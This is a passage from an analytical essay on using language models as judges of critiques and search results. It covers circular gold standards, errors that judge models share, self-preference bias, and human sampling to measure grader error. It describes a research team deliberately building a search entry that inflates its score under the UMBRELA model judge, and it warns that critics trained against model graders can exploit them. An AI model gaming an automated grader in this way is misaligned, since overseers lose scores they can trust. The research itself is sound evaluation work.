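Each PremiseCheck flag also comes with the premise that Jev rejected, so a person can check one statement instead of the whole comment, but they still need to look at the paper. For example, one reviewer complained that Section 1 of a paper didn't cite CLIP, a model that links images and text. Jev gave this premise a probability of 0.04, probably because the paper cites CLIP in Section 4. The reviewer was right, and the authors added the citation.

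## When models help make the standard that models are judged by

People supplied the gold labels in most of the studies so far, but a model had often written, split or selected what they labelled. A standard made this way is circular if it depends on the judgments of the model under test, or of similar models. A score based on a circular standard can still be right, but it hides certain errors, and which ones depends on what the model did.

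### Four ways a model can shape the standard

| What the model does | Error that becomes invisible | Human check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the reference list | Points that both the list and the tested critique miss | Write separate lists for a random sample of texts |
| Makes the units that people label | Content that the decomposer dropped | Read the original texts and look for missing content |
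| Chooses which items people see | Errors in the items it passed over | Label a random sample of those items too |
| Replaces the person who checks another model | Mistakes that both models make | Recheck a random sample of verdicts, including agreed ones |

MetaCritique combined the first two, since GPT-4 wrote both the reference critiques and the claims that students labelled. Peerify's researchers used a model-written reference list to choose their decomposer.

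When models select what people review, their influence is easier to overlook because people still make the final judgment. When Seo and colleagues corrected standard test sets, reviewers saw only labels that some model had disputed, so a wrong label that every model agreed with stayed in place. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, mentions a similar arrangement for web search. The model UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them, so no assessor would see a passage it wrongly rejected.

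When a model replaces the human checker altogether, a mistake that it shares with the model being judged looks like agreement. How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

### Shared errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, the decision model that PremiseCheck uses, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. One of its tests came from HealthBench, where a judge decides whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. Physicians had already judged the same cases. Measured against their decisions, Jev got 92 cases wrong, and the language models made the same mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts on those cases.

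If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be 27.5%. This baseline uses how often each model gives the same wrong answer on other replies with the same criterion and human label, so it accounts for criteria on which a model is generally too strict or too lenient.

A language model checking Jev would thus catch about 44% of its errors instead of 72.5%. Jev was right about 77% of the time on HealthBench, and the language models were right about 75% of the time on average. At those rates, about one in six verdicts that Jev and a language model agree on would be wrong, compared with one in ten at the baseline.

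The overlap was largest where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven other datasets, in which people had rated essays, dialogues and answers on a scale. The language models repeated 96.0% of these errors, against an expected 50.3%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%. The three language models' combined verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

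Some of these shared errors may be the human raters' mistakes. In one case, a ChatGPT answer falsely said that an SD card doesn't need a power supply, and two of three raters called it entirely accurate. Jev and all three language models called it partially accurate, and the study counts that verdict as an error. Raters also disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 confident errors for which several ratings exist. The HealthBench cases are better evidence of real shared mistakes. The physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 most confident errors there, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts.

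### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own work may accept a mistake for the same reason it made it, or prefer the style in which it writes. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The bias in favour of a model's own answer is

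$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank the model gives its own answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank the other seven models give it. Because everyone ranks the same answer, a model doesn't look biased just for writing good answers.

| Model | Average rank from all eight judges | Bias, in places | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
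|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

In the main condition, which gave the judges five criteria, all eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In a smaller test on 100 questions without criteria, the average was 1.26, and the bias was clear for every model except Qwen3.8 27B. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places, so hiding names does not protect against it.

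The sizes of these biases are hard to compare across models. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges ranked it about second on average, so its bias couldn't be much larger than one place. The Qwen figures may reflect poor judgment rather than favouritism. A judge that ranked answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, which would look like favouritism if the other judges ranked them near the bottom. Poor judgment can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 when the other judges ranked them in the middle, at about 4.7.

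The more basic limit is that the other judges are also models. If only one of the eight models identified the right treatment, it would correctly rank its own answer higher than the other seven did. Physicians were still reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so nobody yet knows how much of the 1.22 places is undeserved.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether poor judgment explains earlier findings of self-preference. They looked at comparisons in which a judge's own answer was the worse of the two, and measured the probability $s$ that it chose its own anyway. They then replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured again:

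$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

A judge that can't answer a question may also fail to recognize the right answer, so it will sometimes choose a wrong one regardless of its source. Only the difference $\Delta s$ counts as self-preference. When experiments from four earlier papers were repeated with this control, only 51% of the examples of self-preference stayed statistically significant. On a reading test, for instance, Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often.

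This is a serious correction to the earlier literature, but it may apply less to current models. On one set of open-ended questions, the remaining effect was zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, but rose with size to 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. A majority vote of three other models decided which answers to those questions were better, so that part of the correction is somewhat circular.

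In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected three human ratings for each of 5,364 answers by nine models, then tested whether each model scored its own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

Agreement between the raters was weak (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noisy ratings can make a fair judge look biased. If a strong model's answers are better than the ratings show, the model will seem to favour itself when it scores them accurately. This could apply to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models in the study.

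The studies suggest that some models favor their own output, but less than early work implied. A team can avoid this direct self-preference by never using a model to grade its own output. Shared errors are harder to avoid, since models from different companies also make the same mistakes.

### When the matching rule decides the result

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked how much a judge misses when it can't see the source of an answer. In one example, an assistant told a user that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price per square foot. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong in three attempts. It flagged the answer when it could read them.

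The researchers tested this on 400 answers in which people had marked 562 errors. The judge wrote its complaints in free text, so something had to decide whether each complaint pointed to a marked error. They tried two rules:

| Matching rule | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generous: a small language model decides whether the complaint identifies the error | 65% | 91% |
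| Strict: the complaint must quote overlapping text | 95% | 92% |

The source helps the judge find far more errors under the generous rule but makes no significant difference under the strict rule. The names are misleading here because the strict rule is more lenient toward a judge without the source. Such a judge objects to most of an answer and quotes it heavily, so it often quotes a marked error by accident.

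The generous rule therefore seems closer to what the researchers wanted to measure, but no person checked its decisions. To test whether the matcher would accept any complaint, Kumar and colleagues paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and it accepted only 3 of 300 pairs. They also had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, repeat the matching, and it agreed with 92% of the decisions made without the source and 96% of those made with it. On a second dataset of news summaries, however, Haiku was much stricter, crediting 75% of complaints compared with the first matcher's 96%.

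Neither test would reveal a type of complaint that both models misjudge, such as one that picks out the right sentence for the wrong reason. A human check could be small, because the two rules disagreed on about 30% of the errors without the source, or roughly 170 cases. The strict rule alone must have counted nearly all of these as found. Having people read the complaints in those cases would largely settle which rule is right.

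Kumar and colleagues base their main conclusion, that judges need the source document, on 1,100 claims with human labels rather than on these figures. The judge only had to say whether each claim was supported, so no matching was necessary. For three judges at very different prices, balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. These results make the conclusion sound even if the jump from 65% to 91% is unreliable.

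Even when researchers know the errors in advance, they still have to match a model's answers to them. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant errors in accepted machine learning papers, with each error undermining one of the paper's main claims. Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages for each of 713 altered papers. The best, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the planted errors, and the worst found 19.8%.

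A critic gets credit if the passage it flags closely resembles one containing the error, or if the model that planted the error accepts the match. That model also listed the passages the error affects. If it listed an unaffected passage by mistake, a critic that flagged that passage would get credit, and a check by the same model probably wouldn't catch the mistake.

Two human annotators judged whether each of the five models had found each of 57 planted errors, which made 285 decisions. They agreed on 253. The automatic matching differed from them on seven of those, and in six it credited a model with finding an error that the annotators said it had missed. Its error rate was therefore about 3%, excluding the 32 decisions on which the annotators disagreed. If it was right on only half of those 32, its overall error rate would be about 8%. That is still small compared with the gap between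 the best and worst models, so the matching probably doesn't determine which models come first and last.

### Is model grading circular by construction?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that better models can't solve the problem. Their argument concerns software in which a language model calls tools, and it rests on three assumptions:

1. The software treats statements from the model and from its tools as interchangeable.
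2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
3. Statements written by a model can affect whether the software treats another statement as established.

Suppose a language model generates a claim that a critique is correct and calls an "expert" tool to confirm it. The tool is another language model, and its output agrees with the claim. The software records this agreement as an observation and treats the claim as established, even though the second model's output isn't based on any new evidence.

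Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the only things that can strengthen support for a statement are a new observation and a new, independently validated inference rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A model's verdict is neither, so they conclude that model grading is unsound wherever the grader's output has the same standing as the output it grades, and that a more capable grader doesn't change this. They present the result as conditional, since it would not apply to software that records model verdicts as hypotheses.

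The argument is right that a second model's agreement shouldn't count as an observation, but that doesn't make the agreement worthless. A second radiologist is the same kind of reader as the first, but still catches some of the first one's mistakes. The value of a second opinion depends on how often it is right when the first is wrong, which researchers can measure. On HealthBench, the second opinion was right in 44% of those cases, which is less than independent errors would give but still substantial.

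Clarke and Dietz make the more practical objection that a developer can build the judge, or something like it, into a web search system, because judging whether a passage is relevant and ranking passages by relevance are the same task. They did this deliberately with an entry to the TREC 2024 track. They pooled results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages, and submitted the resulting ranking. The entry placed 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human judgments.

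Their paper also gives individual scores from the simulation described earlier, in which every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, a nearly perfect score, when UMBRELA judged the results, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did. The two rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems. Ten pairs of closely matched systems are weak evidence of a reversal, but UMBRELA's scores were clearly inflated. Reordering with UMBRELA did improve the systems' scores from human judges, but it also made UMBRELA unreliable for judging those systems. A team that trains a critic against a model grader could face the same problem.

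Clarke and Dietz add that only people can set the standard, because search systems exist to serve people. This argument is convincing for relevance, which depends on what a person finds useful, but less so for critiques, because whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on what its readers believe. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that any fixed set of judgments, whether made by people or models, also limits what an evaluation can recognize. A system loses points if it finds a relevant document that the judges missed.

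### Measuring the grader with a human sample

One reply to these objections is that a team can measure the grader's errors instead of trusting it. Suppose a model has graded 10,000 critique points. The team picks 300 at random, and experts judge them without seeing the model's verdicts. If the experts disagree with the model on 30, its overall rate of disagreement with experts is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%. This estimate is valid whatever causes the model's errors, even if other models share them. The team can then correct the average score with the methods described earlier. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* itself suggests a second round of relevance assessments to estimate a classifier's error rates.

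This reply also fits Romanchuk and Bondar's framework. Sampling theory is a validated rule, and the expert labels are new observations as long as the score is meant to reflect expert judgment. The model's verdict therefore no longer has to serve as evidence of its own correctness.

The sample has to start from the material the model was given, though, because people who label only the points a model extracted can't find the ones it dropped. The team also needs a new sample when the systems change. The entry built to exploit UMBRELA would have kept its high place if the organizers had relied on error rates from ordinary entries, but human labels on a sample of its own results would have exposed it.

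The reply is weakest where people can't reliably judge the critiques. Suppose 100 of 1,000 critique points are wrong, but experts can recognize only 60 of them. Grader A rejects exactly those 60, and grader B rejects all 100. A agrees with the experts' labels on every point and B on only 96% of them, although B is the better grader. Having the experts label more points would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

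The problem is serious for peer reviews, because when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, a second agreed only 36% of the time. A team therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the experts noticing the error.

### Evidence from outside the judges

Planted errors are the most widely applicable option. An expert who might never find a subtle flaw can often confirm it when shown the change. In one check for *FLAWS*, annotators confirmed that 53 of 59 errors planted by Gemini and 57 of 59 planted by GPT-5 were real. Planted errors are best for measuring recall and are of little use for measuring precision, because a paper may already have had other flaws, and a critic that reports one of those gets no credit.

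Planted errors also need to resemble the errors that a critic will meet in practice. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors for *FLAWS*, then discarded those it considered too easy and those it could find itself. After this and other filtering, 632 remained. Gemini filtered its own errors in a similar way, so the best score of 39.1% applies to errors that these two models tend to miss, not to errors in general. Chance partly determined which errors survived, since GPT-5 still found 31% of its own surviving errors when it read the finished papers. Xi and colleagues exclude each model's results on its own errors when they rank the critics. This removes one source of bias, but the errors are still selected for being hard for these two models to find. People can plant the errors instead, but the effort keeps the sets small, and an earlier study that *FLAWS* cites used 13 papers.

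Tests that a computer can run avoid human and model judgment at the point of scoring. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge's report back to the model that had written the answer, let it revise, and had a program check the result. They didn't use another model to score the revisions, because errors shared by the two judges would look like improvement. The answers had to follow instructions that a program can check:

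| What the model received before revising | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that couldn't see the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the failed instructions | 90% |

The program shows clearly that the uninformed judge did harm. It is worse at identifying a helpful critique, because even a perfect list was only three points better than a bare request to revise. Without the comparison to a bare request, a useless critique could have received credit for the three points gained by revising alone. This kind of test also measures the effect of the whole report, so a report with false complaints can still lead to a better answer. It works only where a program can check success, as with code, many mathematics problems and simple formatting rules.

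Formal proofs provide the firmest verdicts. If a critic claims that a step in a proof doesn't follow, but a proof checker verifies that step, the critic is wrong about the formal version. Someone still has to check that the formal version matches what the author meant. The solver that Ryu and colleagues used on peer reviews, for example, couldn't check whether a reviewer had meant the premises that a model wrote out. Most complaints about experiments, such as that a sample is unrepresentative, have no formal version.

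Authors' replies cover those complaints, but authors have their own motives, and Peerify's reply-based labels barely predicted its manuscript-based ones. An admission against the author's interests is more believable than a denial. Retractions are the clearest case, but Xi and colleagues report that authors' retraction notes are often vague and may not identify the error. A retraction can therefore show that a paper has a serious flaw without showing whether a critic found it. The most useful replies are specific and lead to a visible change in the paper, like the missing citation that authors added after a reviewer complained, because anyone can compare the two versions.
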